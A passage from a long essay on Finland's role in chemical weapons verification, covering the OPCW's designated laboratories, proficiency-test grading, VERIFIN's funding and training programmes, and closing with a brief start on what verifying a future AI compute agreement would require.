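Still, politics may not explain the whole difference. A small culture of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, so inspectors cannot look for missing tonnes as they can with chemical precursors. The experts in VEREX also had only about two years and worked largely on paper, while the Finns had spent nearly two decades making compounds, measuring them and publishing the results. The biological treaty might have fared somewhat better with a comparable record, though that probably would not have overcome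 the American objections about secrecy.

### Samples in the treaty text

Part II of the treaty's Verification Annex sets out what happens to samples. Several of its rules have a Finnish counterpart.

| Rule in the Annex | Earlier Finnish work |
|---|---|
| Site staff take samples when inspectors ask, and analysis takes place on site where possible | Sampling methods and field instruments, which the project developed with the Finnish defence forces |
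| The Director-General certifies laboratories and oversees the standardisation of their equipment and procedures | Papers from 1978 to 1980 proposing standard techniques and reference data |
| At least two designated laboratories analyse any sample sent away from the site | International tests of whether laboratories agree, from 1989 |
| The inspection report describes the laboratories' equipment and methods | Published methods that other chemists could check, from 1977 |

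Standardisation is the closest match between the Finnish work and the treaty. But anyone planning a network of laboratories would soon think of common standards, so the similarity does not show that the drafters took the idea from Finland. The Annex's section on samples names no analytical technique and does not mention reference data, because the drafters left these details to whoever would run the organisation.

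The dates weaken some of the other matches. Moss notes that Britain's 1976 draft treaty already let inspectors take samples at factories, a year before the first Blue Book. Bernauer's guide to the negotiations, completed in December 1989, reprints a draft protocol on inspection procedures. Finland published its first interlaboratory results in 1990, so they cannot have prompted that protocol, though they may have influenced later revisions.

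Some Finnish ideas did not enter the treaty. The 1972 working paper suggested starting with nerve agents and tracking yellow phosphorus through industry. The treaty instead covers all chemical weapons from the start, and its schedules include several compounds made from phosphorus but not phosphorus itself.

Governments did not set up a network of air-monitoring stations either. Moss reports a Finnish finding that chemists might detect a release of a few kilograms of agent from hundreds of kilometres downwind. This could have appealed to states that wanted to keep inspectors out, since the stations could be in a neighbouring country. But air monitoring could not be used to count shells in a bunker or confirm that a state had destroyed them, which became two of the inspectors' main jobs.

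### What other countries contributed

Much of the treaty's structure came from countries other than Finland. In 1973 the Netherlands proposed an organisation with a plenary conference, a board and a secretariat, roughly the structure the OPCW has today. The proposal also listed banned substances and let states keep small amounts for protective purposes. Japan's 1974 draft called for a dedicated verification agency and controls on the chemicals now known as precursors. West Germany suggested scoring chemicals by how suitable they were as weapons, an idea that influenced the schedules.

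Britain's 1976 draft included a national authority in each member state to collect data, and in 1985 Britain described an inspection service under a director-general. Canada's *Systems study international verification organisation* (1987) derived the skills and personnel an inspectorate would need from the inspections the treaty would require.

Sweden's influence was partly procedural. Its ambassador, Rolf Ekeus, chaired the committee on chemical weapons in 1984 and adopted the "rolling text", a single draft in which disputed passages were put in square brackets. This discouraged delegates from debating points they had already settled. Sweden chaired the committee again in 1987 and 1990, but Finland never did because it was not a member.

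Several of these countries also did practical research. Norwegian defence chemists studied how to find chemical agents in snow. A 1974 American paper on destroying mustard gas warned that a state could stage parts of the process if it restricted what observers saw. In 1979 Britain and West Germany invited delegates to workshops. The delegates toured factories that made phosphorus products and saw workers dismantling a former British pilot plant for chemical weapons at Nancekuke in Cornwall.

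The British later reported traces of the nerve agent sarin in the Nancekuke equipment some twenty years after production, although workers had steam-cleaned the equipment twice. A government that wondered whether a cheat could clean up before inspectors came could learn more from this finding than from a sample prepared by friendly chemists.

The workshops were also praised on the record by a delegate, and similar testimony is hard to find for the Finnish work. On 26 April 1979 the Australian delegate, Thomson, told the Committee on Disarmament that the workshops had been "of real assistance" to his delegation's thinking. He particularly valued the chance for scientists, defence staff and diplomats to talk informally. Delegates could understand a factory visit in a day, but they needed a chemist to interpret a volume of mass spectra. The Finnish books may therefore have influenced governments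 through their technical advisers, whose opinions seldom appear in the conference's records.

### How Finnish methods reached the OPCW

Finland's contribution is easier to trace in the OPCW's laboratories. Late in the negotiations, the committee in Geneva set up a technical group on the instruments, databases and laboratories that verification would need. After states signed the treaty, a preparatory commission and its provisional secretariat had just over four years to work out how to put it into practice.

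In 1994 the secretariat, the future inspectorate, ran an interlaboratory test to try out the collection of Finnish procedures that Rautio had edited that same year. This is the best evidence of Finnish influence on how the treaty was implemented, because the secretariat asked foreign laboratories to work from a text that Finland had published, although it did not require them to keep using it.

Finland also supplied teaching material. The Conference on Disarmament (1992) listed a Finnish basic course in the methods and instruments of verification analysis among its documents on chemical weapons, so before the treaty was finished, governments without trained chemists could see what their staff would have to learn.

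The origin of the OPCW's Central Analytical Database is less clear. Moss says that the Finnish chemists published a database of the chemicals that agents decay into. Tuomioja (2013), in *Finland and Arms Control*, told VERIFIN's anniversary audience that the institute had actively participated in creating and updating the OPCW database. As foreign minister, he had reason to be generous, because his ministry pays for most of the institute's activities. But he was addressing the OPCW's Director-General, who was well placed to notice a false claim. Given both accounts, Finnish data probably helped to start the database.

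However, "participated" could mean that Finland was one of several contributors. The project's early collection of nearly 150 compounds was equal to about 3 per cent of what the database held in 2014, so most of the entries probably came from other laboratories or from later work. Finland's larger contribution may have been to show that a useful entry contained a spectrum and a retention index, recorded under conditions that another laboratory could repeat.

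Finnish chemists could also explain their procedures in person to the people deciding how to use them. According to the University of Helsinki, Rautio joined the project at Miettinen's request and gradually moved from laboratory work to international meetings on verification analysis. She headed VERIFIN from 1994. VERIFIN's *National authority* reports that the institute has supported the OPCW by taking part in its Executive Council, where member governments sit, and its Scientific Advisory Board. Such influence leaves few documents and is hard to separate from that of the Dutch, American and other experts the Finns worked with.

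Moss overstates the results of the interlaboratory tests. He writes that they produced no false negatives, which made the results "impressively reliable", and he mentions paint and concrete, the materials used in the 1991 test. But the Canadian account of that test, which is more specific and closer to the work, reports that most laboratories missed something. Moss also suggests that a 1974 Pugwash meeting probably stimulated the Finnish research, although the research had begun in 1973. His praise for the project therefore deserves some caution.

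The poor results were arguably more useful to the OPCW than good ones would have been, because they gave the secretariat a reason to examine national laboratories before accepting them. If every laboratory had found every chemical, the secretariat might have accepted them on reputation.

### If Finland had stayed out

Without Finland, governments would probably have signed much the same treaty at about the same time. The two superpowers would still have changed their positions, and Australia would still have had a nearly finished text to complete. The rules on samples would also have looked similar, because Britain had proposed factory sampling in 1976 and governments that distrusted one another had an obvious reason to want more than one laboratory.

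Without Finland, the laboratory system would more likely have suffered. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States had chemists who could have written procedures and prepared test samples, but all three countries belonged to NATO. Soviet and Chinese laboratories did analyse samples from a Dutch defence laboratory in 1991, but neutral Finland coordinated that series, and relations between East and West had improved by then. In 1980 they might well have refused. Sweden was the most likely substitute, since it was neutral, belonged to the conference and had respected experts. It would have had to keep funding the work through years when the talks made no progress.

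A later start might not have done much harm in the end. The preparatory commission had four years to organise tests, and the OPCW's designated laboratories did not analyse genuine samples until the Syria investigation in 2013, about sixteen years after the treaty entered into force. But nobody could have counted on that delay, and if someone had used nerve agents in the summer of 1997, the OPCW would have needed chemists who had already practised together, using methods that other governments had seen. Korhonen had already argued in 1971 that the capacity must be ready well before anyone needed it.

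## Becoming and remaining a laboratory the OPCW can use

The Finnish project could have ended when its funding or research questions ran out, but once states had signed the treaty, the inspectorate would need laboratories that could take a sample at short notice, year after year. In September 1994 the project became VERIFIN, an independent institute at the University of Helsinki. Suomi attributes the change to the signing of the treaty, because an institute seemed better suited to the work the treaty would bring. Finland ratified the treaty the following February. The foreign ministry continued to fund VERIFIN and appointed it Finland's National Authority.

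The new status probably also made accreditation easier. An accrediting body looks for an organisation with its own staff, records and lines of responsibility, and a partnership of university departments and a military laboratory would have been awkward to assess. Suomi does not mention this motive, but by May 1997 accreditation was one of the OPCW's criteria for designating laboratories.

On 16 November 1998 the OPCW's Director-General announced the first seven designated laboratories. The OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Samples* (1998) does not name them, but Suomi counts VERIFIN among the first that year. An OPCW press release (2022) dates VERIFIN's designation for both environmental and biomedical samples to 1996. That must be a mistake, because the OPCW did not exist until 1997 and did not designate laboratories for biomedical samples before 2016.

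### What a laboratory has to prove

A laboratory needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and the accreditation must cover the analysis of chemical warfare agents. It must also do well in the OPCW's proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse samples without knowing what is in them. Under the current conditions, given in the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), the laboratory must have taken at least three of the last five tests, and its three most recent grades must be three As, or two As and a B.

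The OPCW has recently held two of these tests a year, and a designated laboratory must normally take part in at least one. The three-in-five condition seems to matter mainly for newcomers. In March 2026 Sweden's laboratory was still designated although it had grades from only two of the last five tests.

Most of the rules for the test are in the OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997). The organisers add relevant chemicals to the samples, typically at 1 to 10 parts per million or more. The laboratory has 15 calendar days from the samples' arrival to analyse them and report. In *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a scientist there called the test a stressful time of "working weekends and long hours".

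The chemists must identify each chemical by at least two techniques that agree. According to Suomi, at least one must be spectrometric, meaning it records a pattern characteristic of the molecule, as mass spectrometry and nuclear magnetic resonance do. The 1997 criteria prefer two spectrometric techniques where the laboratory has them. The report must include all the supporting data and state whether the chemists compared the unknown with a known sample, a database entry or only their own interpretation of its spectrum. The chemists must also describe their methods in detail or refer to a recommended operating procedure, so a laboratory could cite the texts Finland had been publishing instead of writing out its methods in full.

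Each correct identification earns a point and each missed chemical loses one. If the original chemical has completely decayed, identifying its degradation product earns the point. The OPCW then converts the result into a grade. Its *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2015) sets out the grading, which is in line with the older rules for environmental samples.

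| Grade | What the laboratory did |
|---|---|
| A | Identified every added chemical |
| B | Missed one |
| C | Missed more than one, but identified more than half |
| D | Identified less than half |
| F | Reported a chemical that was not there, colluded with another laboratory or falsified its results |
| F† | Revealed confidential information or failed to report in time |

A grade of F ends a laboratory's designation, while an F† only suspends it. Any laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause and the remedy before the next test, or the OPCW will not let it take part.

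The 1997 criteria define a false positive more fairly than the 1991 interlaboratory test did. A reported chemical counts as one only if it was not in the sample and could not have formed there, so a laboratory would no longer fail for correctly reporting the triethanolamine in the Dutch concrete.

The penalties still encourage caution. Suppose a chemist is 80 per cent sure of a faint signal and has correctly identified everything else. Reporting it brings an 80 per cent chance of an A and a 20 per cent chance of losing designation. Leaving it out brings a B at worst, and a laboratory with two recent As would keep its designation, so the chemist will sensibly leave it out. This caution protects innocent states, but it might also lead a laboratory to leave a real trace out of its report after an attack.

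### An invented laboratory's results

If an accredited laboratory identifies all six added chemicals in one test, five of six in the next and all six in a third, its grades are A, B and A, and it qualifies for designation. After a fourth test, the OPCW looks at the second, third and fourth grades, so whether the laboratory still qualifies depends on the new grade.

| Fourth test | Latest three grades | Consequence |
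|---|---|---|
| Identifies all six | B, A, A | The laboratory keeps its designation |
| Identifies five | B, A, B | The OPCW suspends it, but an A in the fifth test restores it |
| Identifies four | B, A, C | The OPCW suspends it for at least three more tests, until the C is no longer among the latest three grades |
| Identifies all six and one that was not there | B, A, F | The laboratory loses its designation and needs three more good grades to regain it |

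A suspended laboratory receives no real samples, though it may do other work for the OPCW. Under the harsher 1998 rules, a laboratory lost its designation outright if it received a C, or two Bs in three tests.

Even the current standard is demanding. Atas, in slides about the designated laboratories, summarises it as at most one missed chemical in three consecutive tests, which in the invented tests means one miss among 18 chemicals. If misses were independent, a laboratory with a 99 per cent chance of finding each chemical would meet the standard about 99 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per chemical it would succeed about 77 per cent of the time, and at 90 per cent it would fail more often than not.

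In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples, in 24 countries, and had suspended four. It did not say which four, but the only laboratories with a C or D among their latest three grades were one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. Between 2023 and 2025 the 29 laboratories received 89 grades: 71 As, 11 Bs, six Cs and one D. None received an F, but a designated laboratory that reported a false positive would have dropped off the list, so these grades do not show that false positives are rare.

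Most of the 29 laboratories belong to defence ministries or armed forces, and none is in Africa. A laboratory that wants to join can begin with an easier exercise, the Chemical Analysis Competency Test, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. The OPCW also pairs some newcomers with experienced laboratories, and the two exchange staff.

### A sample's route to the laboratory

A real sample must stay traceable from the moment site staff hand it over. Inspectors put a tamper-evident seal on each container, and everyone who later takes charge of it signs for it. This chain of custody lets the OPCW answer a state that claims someone switched or contaminated the sample.

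Once the inspectors have divided the material and done what analysis they can on site, portions that need further work go to the OPCW's own laboratory near The Hague. Its staff replace the inspectors' codes with new ones and send matching sets to at least two designated laboratories. A set can contain the sample, a blank and a control sample to which the OPCW has added known chemicals.

The receiving chemists also prepare a blank of their own, to reveal any contamination in their laboratory.

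The control sample tests the laboratory while it analyses real samples, and a laboratory that gets the control wrong can lose its designation. The control also makes lying riskier. Suppose the chemists find an agent in two unmarked containers and their government wants them to hide the one from the site. If they cannot tell which is which and deny one at random, they have an even chance of denying the control and being exposed. If they deny both, they are certain to be exposed. The protection is weaker if the control contains something that is very unlikely to have come from the site, since the chemists may then guess which container it is. The second laboratory's report could still expose them.

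The laboratories send their findings to the OPCW, which compares them and considers them alongside the inspectors' other evidence. The OPCW (2026) reported to its members that inspectors and their Syrian counterparts visited eight undeclared sites in Syria in November 2025 and January 2026 and took 15 samples at three of them. At one site, a sample from August 2025 had already tested positive for a chemical warfare agent and its degradation products. The inspectors went back for four more samples, to be analysed at designated laboratories, because the OPCW wanted more evidence before deciding what the finding meant.

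Real cases take up the same chemists and instruments as proficiency tests. Since 2016 the OPCW has been able to count good work on real samples as an A in the laboratory's next test. For this credit, the OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015) require that the laboratory correctly identified the chemicals in the control samples and that the case involved at least as much work as a test.

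### What is known of VERIFIN's record

Between 2023 and 2025, VERIFIN was graded in three environmental tests (the second of 2023, the second of 2024 and the first of 2025) and received an A in each. The 2024 grade carries a footnote mark, as do those of five other laboratories in that test. These results meet all the conditions on tests and show no lapse. They do not prove that VERIFIN has kept its status continuously since 1998, because a laboratory that loses its status can regain it.

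The grades are also slightly weaker evidence of VERIFIN's skill in chemistry than they seem. A laboratory can earn an A by preparing the test samples or evaluating other laboratories' answers, as well as by analysing samples. All three take skill, but only a laboratory that sits the test has to find unknown chemicals within 15 days, while other laboratories work on the same material.

VERIFIN's part in particular investigations is largely hidden. The OPCW does not disclose which designated laboratories contribute to which activities, and all of them work under confidentiality agreements, so it is not publicly known whether the Syrian samples of 2025 and 2026 went to Helsinki. VERIFIN's best-documented honour, the OPCW–The Hague Award of 2014, was given for developing analytical tools and does not link it to any case.

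The OPCW has good reason for the secrecy, because a government that knew which two laboratories held the samples from its territory could put pressure on them or attack their reputations before they reported. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the OPCW spreads its cases among laboratories in rival countries or relies on the same few each time.

### Blood and urine

Since 2016, the OPCW has been able to designate laboratories for biomedical samples separately from environmental samples. A laboratory may hold either designation or both, and VERIFIN holds both. The body breaks an agent down and binds some of it to proteins, so chemists may be looking for very small amounts of an altered chemical. This work requires more sensitive instruments than most soil analysis, and staff who know how to handle biological material.

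The OPCW planned only one biomedical test a year, so it judges a laboratory on its last two grades, which must be two As or an A and a B. Two Bs in a row lead to suspension, as does a single C. A laboratory with a C has to wait until that grade is no longer one of its last two, which takes two more tests, or about two years. In the environmental tests, a laboratory that takes every test can replace three grades in about 18 months.

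At first the OPCW also accepted unaccredited methods, as long as the laboratory's accreditation covered handling and documenting samples. If it had waited for enough laboratories to accredit every method, none would have been designated to examine victims' blood in the meantime.

National laboratories help run the tests, sometimes in surprising pairings. For the eleventh biomedical test, the OPCW (2025) arranged for Britain's defence laboratory to help prepare the samples and a Chinese military medical laboratory to help evaluate the results. The samples were due to leave Britain on 27 February 2026. Each government had to accept the other's laboratory in a job where carelessness or bias could cause its own laboratory to lose its designation.

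### Tracing where an agent came from

Designation covers identifying the chemicals in a sample. Investigators increasingly also want to know who made them, which is the aim of chemical forensics. Two workshops that make the same nerve agent may use different raw materials, reactions or purification methods, and each choice leaves its own impurities.

A chemist compares the impurities in a sample from an attack with those in a known stock or in batches made by different routes. A resemblance is stronger evidence if few unrelated samples share it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a profile this similar would appear in 90 per cent of samples from the suspected stock and in 5 per cent of samples from elsewhere. The match is then 18 times as likely if the agent came from that stock. If other evidence had put the chance that it did at 20 per cent, the match would raise it to about 82 per cent.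 That is strong support, but hardly enough for an accusation on its own.

Comparing impurity profiles is also harder to standardise than identifying a chemical. Two laboratories can agree that a sample contains sarin even if one has a much more sensitive instrument. But that instrument may detect 30 impurities where the other detects 12, so their profiles of the same sample will differ. Decay in soil alters the profile further.

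In 2023, VERIFIN's chemists and foreign colleagues proposed a common quality control sample to address differences between instruments. Every laboratory would measure the same known mixture, and one that failed to detect part of it would know that its profiles were unreliable. Chemical forensics is in some ways where ordinary identification was in the late 1980s, with capable laboratories that still have to show they get comparable answers. An OPCW working group on chemical forensics completed its mandate in 2026, but the OPCW still has only environmental and biomedical designations, so no laboratory can yet qualify specifically for tracing an agent's origin.

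### Ricin and a proposed third network

Testing for toxins of biological origin, or biotoxins, is further along. The OPCW organised seven biotoxin exercises and a trial proficiency test between 2016 and 2024, and ran a second trial, on ricin, from August 2025 to March 2026. It prepared the samples and marked the answers itself (OPCW, 2026). Governments nominated 31 laboratories, of which three withdrew and two switched to taking the test on a trial basis. Of the 26 regular participants, 21 received an A, three a B and two a D, and none reported a false positive.

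About 81 per cent of the laboratories found the ricin in every sample that contained it. Only five laboratories found everything in the 1991 test, but they had to look for six chemicals rather than one. The two D grades are perhaps more informative, because those laboratories missed the ricin in more than half of the samples even though their governments had thought them good enough to nominate.

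The trial did not count towards any designation. In October 2026 the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council considered a draft decision to set up a network of laboratories for biotoxin analysis. The UK government supported it in its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, arguing that the OPCW could then quickly help to identify a toxin and trace it to whoever had used it. The trials so far give good grounds for hoping that the OPCW could quickly help to identify a toxin, but they did not test whether laboratories could trace ricin to its source.

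### The November 2026 conference and the missing money

The OPCW's member states met in The Hague from 23 to 27 November 2026. By then the Council had unanimously backed both the decision on biotoxins and a revised budget for 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. The budget needed the conference's approval, and the network probably did too, since the conference had created the biomedical designation in 2015. The Council's unanimity made approval of both likely. The budget provided for 241 inspections of civilian industry, which the UK welcomed as a return to the earlier number.

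The conference also elected new Council members. Poland and Estonia won the eastern European seats with 117 and 111 votes, while Russia received 46, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). Russia had lost its seat in 2023 and failed to regain it in each following year. Sudan also lost its seat, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026).

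Russia's two designated laboratories got an A in every environmental test they were graded on from 2023 to 2025. Britain told the same conference that Russia was the gravest threat to the treaty. A state can lose an election because other governments distrust it, but its laboratories keep their status as long as they find the right chemicals. This helps the network survive political quarrels, but it also means the OPCW must choose carefully which laboratories to send samples to.

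The more immediate threat was financial. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid US contributions. Gregory Koblentz, an American weapons expert, said in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) that by October the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution for 2026. That left €13.6 million unpaid, about two-thirds of the roughly €20 million shortfall, so other members were probably behind as well. The OPCW had already spent an €8 million reserve.

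Director-General Sabrina Dallafior asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December and review its plans for 2027, as TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reported. The pause included training and deployments in Syria, even where voluntary contributions paid part of the cost. She also warned that the OPCW would have to halt planned operations from 1 January unless members paid their arrears, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026). The approved budget covers 241 inspections, but carrying them out depends on members paying their contributions.

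The designated laboratories are less exposed than the inspectors. Under the biomedical rules, for example, the OPCW supplies the test samples free and the laboratory or its government pays for everything else, so VERIFIN can keep its instruments running and its chemists in practice on Finnish money. In October 2026 the OPCW was still planning tests. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists a tentative schedule for 2027 and 2028 and a call for laboratories to join the twelfth biomedical test. But the laboratories cannot collect their own evidence, and if the inspectors stay in The Hague, even a laboratory with perfect grades will have no new samples from Syria to analyse.

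## Costs, training and control by the funding ministry

The fullest account of VERIFIN's costs and funders is *VERIFIN Training Programme on Verification of Chemical Weapons* (2011), an evaluation by three outside consultants for the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland. The ministry asked them to judge the training courses, but they also described the institute's staff, budget and board.

### What the institute costs

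In 2010 VERIFIN had 17 staff, most of them scientists. The ministry's political department, which handles arms control, gave it about €400,000 a year on average, and the development department added about €450,000 from the foreign aid budget. Even after adjusting for inflation, the total of about €850,000 is several times what the finance ministry promised for 1973. But it was only about €50,000 per member of staff, which would hardly cover salaries, rent and the upkeep of mass spectrometers, so VERIFIN needed other income. The evaluators list other projects, the Swiss laboratory at Spiez and the university as sources.

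The evaluators also put the political department's share of the budget at 27 per cent and the share from aid at 20 per cent. These percentages do not fit the average grants. If the political department's €400,000 was 27 per cent of the budget, the total was about €1.5 million, but if the €450,000 from aid was 20 per cent, the total was €2.25 million. The two shares also add up to only 47 per cent, although both Tuomioja, in 2013, and the evaluators said that most of the money came from the ministry.

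One possible explanation is that the grants are averages over several years and the percentages describe a single year. In 2010 VERIFIN spent about €446,000 of aid money. If that was 20 per cent of the budget, the political department must have paid about €600,000. That is possible but unusually high, at about one and a half times its average.

The percentages may be wrong. The evaluators made other errors, such as giving the cost of the main training course in 2009 as about €244,000 in one place and €136,000 in another. The average grants are probably more reliable, because the accounts for 2008 to 2010 show aid spending of about €480,000 a year, close to the stated €450,000. With grants of €850,000, the ministry paid more than half only if the whole budget was below €1.7 million. It was almost certainly the largest funder, but it may not have provided most of the budget.

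### Where the aid money went

The accounts show how VERIFIN spent the development department's money, here in thousands of euros. Rounding explains small differences in the totals.

| Use | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses paid for entirely from aid | 138 | 138 | 159 |
| Courses and internships shared with other funders | 50 | 43 | 52 |
| Research | 107 | 100 | 32 |
| Administration | 181 | 240 | 202 |
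| Total | 476 | 520 | 446 |

Administration was the largest expense each year, and rent made up about half of it. The Basic Course lasted three to four months and cost between €17,000 and €22,000 per trainee, including a share of administration.

In 2008 and 2009 about a fifth of the aid money went to research. VERIFIN argued that it had to be a designated laboratory to teach this kind of analysis, and that new methods might lead to new courses. The evaluators found nothing in the materials for the longer courses that came directly from the research, although the research had helped with workshops for laboratories preparing for the OPCW's proficiency tests. It seemed to them that VERIFIN charged research to the aid budget when it had no other money to fund it.

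This arrangement probably helped keep the laboratory ready, because the same chemists taught, did research and analysed samples. But a new method for identifying a rare nerve agent is hard to count as help to a poor country.

### Who came to Helsinki and what they learned

The Finnish project began teaching chemists from developing countries in 1990, before the CWC existed. VERIFIN continued the courses, which are open to countries that have signed or joined the CWC and are eligible for development aid. According to VERIFIN's *Training*, the organisers pay for flights and accommodation and give each participant a daily allowance (€42 in 2019).

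The Basic Course usually took four people at a time. They spent about four weeks on the theory of gas chromatography and mass spectrometry, three weeks preparing samples and another three solving a problem on their own. They also learned to find faults in the instruments. Some returned for the Advanced Course, where they concentrated on interpreting results from techniques such as nuclear magnetic resonance.

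In 2002 VERIFIN added a shorter course for officials. It covers how to set up a National Authority, collect data from companies, prepare declarations and escort inspectors. Two-week workshops, partly funded by the OPCW, followed in 2003. From 2009 VERIFIN also helped teach a basic course at Protechnik, a laboratory in South Africa, where conditions were more like those African chemists faced at home.

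For courses paid for entirely from aid, the OPCW passed VERIFIN's invitations to governments, and candidates applied directly to VERIFIN. The institute looked for suitable work experience, good English and, if possible, a connection with the National Authority. It also wanted each group to have a similar level of training and tried to balance regions and sexes. Between 2000 and 2010, 28 per cent of participants in these courses came from the least developed countries, and 31 per cent were women. For a time trainees shared rooms in pairs, so VERIFIN could not easily accept just one woman into a group of four.

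The number of trainees grew quickly once there were more short courses. VERIFIN had trained 572 people from 125 countries by July 2010 and, according to Tuomioja, over 900 chemists from 133 countries by October 2013. By the end of 2023 the total was 1,910 experts from 141 countries, an increase of about 100 people a year over the previous decade. Someone who came for eight days counts the same in these totals as someone who stayed for four months.

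### Two evaluations

The ministry commissioned its first review of the training from Timo Kivimäki, who reported in 2002. He found that the courses had helped developing countries meet their reporting duties under the treaty, but that many trainees returned to laboratories that lacked suitable instruments. He also saw a dilemma in choosing countries, because the poorest needed the training most but were least able to use it. He suggested that Finnish embassies follow up on the results and that VERIFIN keep a mailing list of former trainees.

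Evaluators returned to the subject in November 2010 and found that VERIFIN still did not follow up on its trainees. They interviewed officials and staff, watched courses in Helsinki and collected 54 questionnaires from current and former trainees. They also visited Ethiopia, Kenya, Malaysia, Vietnam, Mexico and Panama. The questionnaire answers are probably too favourable, since people who had benefited were more likely to reply and some respondents were still taking a course. The longer courses had no examination, so the evaluators could not check the answers against marks. The visits were a better test of whether people used what they had learned.

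The trainees praised the teaching, especially the practical work. Of the 54 respondents, 38 said they had trained colleagues, and four former trainees had become OPCW inspectors. The clearest benefit came from the short course for officials, which had made countries better at preparing their declarations. This may be because every National Authority has to submit a declaration each year and could use the training immediately.

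The laboratory training was harder to put into practice. In Ethiopia and Kenya, the evaluators found expensive instruments idle for lack of spare parts, supplies and maintenance. Local chemists were instead making good use of simpler methods. Malaysia and Indonesia had better resources and wanted designated laboratories, but neither had yet passed the proficiency tests. In Mexico, responsibility for the treaty had moved between ministries, and the evaluators had to give the National Authority the names of its former trainees.

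The evaluation for the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland concluded that the courses served the treaty well but fitted poorly with the aims of Finnish aid. In the poorest countries, pollution was a more pressing danger than chemical weapons. The same instruments can measure pesticides, but VERIFIN mainly taught chemists to identify the chemicals in a sample. Pollution control also requires them to measure how much of each chemical is present. The selection rules favoured well-qualified individuals over the laboratories that most needed help.

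The evaluators blamed this partly on a split within the ministry. The development department paid for the training, but the political department supervised it, so the aid experts had little say. VERIFIN wrote its own three-year plans and received the contract without competition. The ministry had said in 2008 that its usual guidelines for planning aid projects would not apply.

The evaluators proposed ending the Basic and Advanced Courses in Helsinki and instead training staff in two or three countries at a time, so that the training would reach whole laboratories. They estimated that €200,000 to €250,000 a year could pay for three or four weeks of training for 15 to 20 people in each of three countries, or roughly €3,300 to €5,600 per person, far less than the Basic Course costs.

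However, the comparison makes the proposal look better than it was, because the Basic Course lasted about 15 weeks at the time and the two would have cost roughly the same per week of teaching. The better argument for training people at home is that they learn on the equipment they will use, and their colleagues learn with them. Training at home would still not solve the shortage of spare parts.

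### What changed after 2011

In 2012 VERIFIN started a programme in which laboratories commit to three years of training, partly in Helsinki and partly on their own premises. Up to 2023 it worked with laboratories in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nepal and Tanzania. The partners for 2024 to 2026 are in Malaysia and Tanzania. The foreign ministry pays for the programme.

VERIFIN no longer lists the Basic and Advanced Courses. Its two-week courses now include quality assurance and quantitative mass spectrometry, which measures the amount of a substance. The US State Department pays for another set of courses, for which VERIFIN's experts first visit each laboratory to find out what it needs and return at the end to assess the training's effect.

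These changes closely match what the evaluators recommended, and the new programme began the year after their report. VERIFIN does not attribute the changes to the evaluation, and some may have had other causes. The course for officials has continued, as the evaluators advised.

### One ministry, several roles

VERIFIN's ties to the foreign ministry could give a government reason to distrust its results. VERIFIN says its board guides and controls its activities and finances. On the board that served from April 2022 to March 2026, the ministry and the university each held three of the eight seats, not counting the institute's director and the secretary. The defence forces and VERIFIN's staff held one each. An undersecretary of state from the ministry chaired the board.

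The institute also works for the state as its National Authority. It collects data from Finnish companies, prepares Finland's declarations and escorts OPCW inspectors. If inspectors took a sample from a Finnish plant and the OPCW sent it to Helsinki, VERIFIN could be checking a declaration it had prepared. The OPCW can avoid this by sending the sample elsewhere.

VERIFIN's analysis of samples from abroad could be seen as biased, because the foreign ministry, which funds it, has interests in most international disputes. Finland can no longer answer that accusation by pointing to its neutrality, since it joined NATO in 2023.

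VERIFIN has also assessed other laboratories' results in the OPCW's tests, and its courses prepare some laboratories to take them. A laboratory that fails might suspect VERIFIN of favouring those it trained, although the published marking rules leave limited room for this.

The OPCW uses unmarked control samples and a second laboratory, so a laboratory that hid a chemical agent would risk being caught. Reporting an agent that wasn't there would be just as risky, because the second laboratory would probably not find it.

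Accreditation gives a different kind of protection, because the standard requires a laboratory to identify risks to its impartiality and keep records that others can follow. Assessors do not usually see the analysis of a particular sample, so accreditation would be less likely than analysis by a second laboratory to expose a single false report.

The 2011 evaluators studied the training and did not look for political interference in analyses. They found that the ministry left VERIFIN largely free to plan its own courses, but it might allow less freedom in analysing a sample that could start a diplomatic crisis. However, a university institute is probably more independent of its government than the many designated laboratories run by defence ministries or armed forces.

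None of these safeguards protects the budget. In 2011 the foreign minister personally had to approve grants above €200,000, and both departments' average grants were well over that. The ministry has signed four-year contracts with VERIFIN since 1994, which gives the institute some security, but a minister unhappy with its work could cut its funding at the next renewal without interfering with its results.

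## What verifying an AI agreement would require

Governments were already negotiating about chemical weapons when Finland chose to work on verification in that field in 1971. No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a country may build, so anyone preparing to verify compliance with such a treaty has to start from the rules it might contain.

To train a large AI model, developers use thousands of specialised chips in a data centre to process huge amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer requests, and it runs on much the same chips. Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps such as one addition or multiplication.

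### What inspectors would have to observe

An agreement might cap the compute used to train any one model. Inspectors would then need to know how many chips a country has, how long they ran, and how much of that compute went into each model. The last may be the hardest to establish, because a developer could split one training run between several sites and declare each part as a separate small run.

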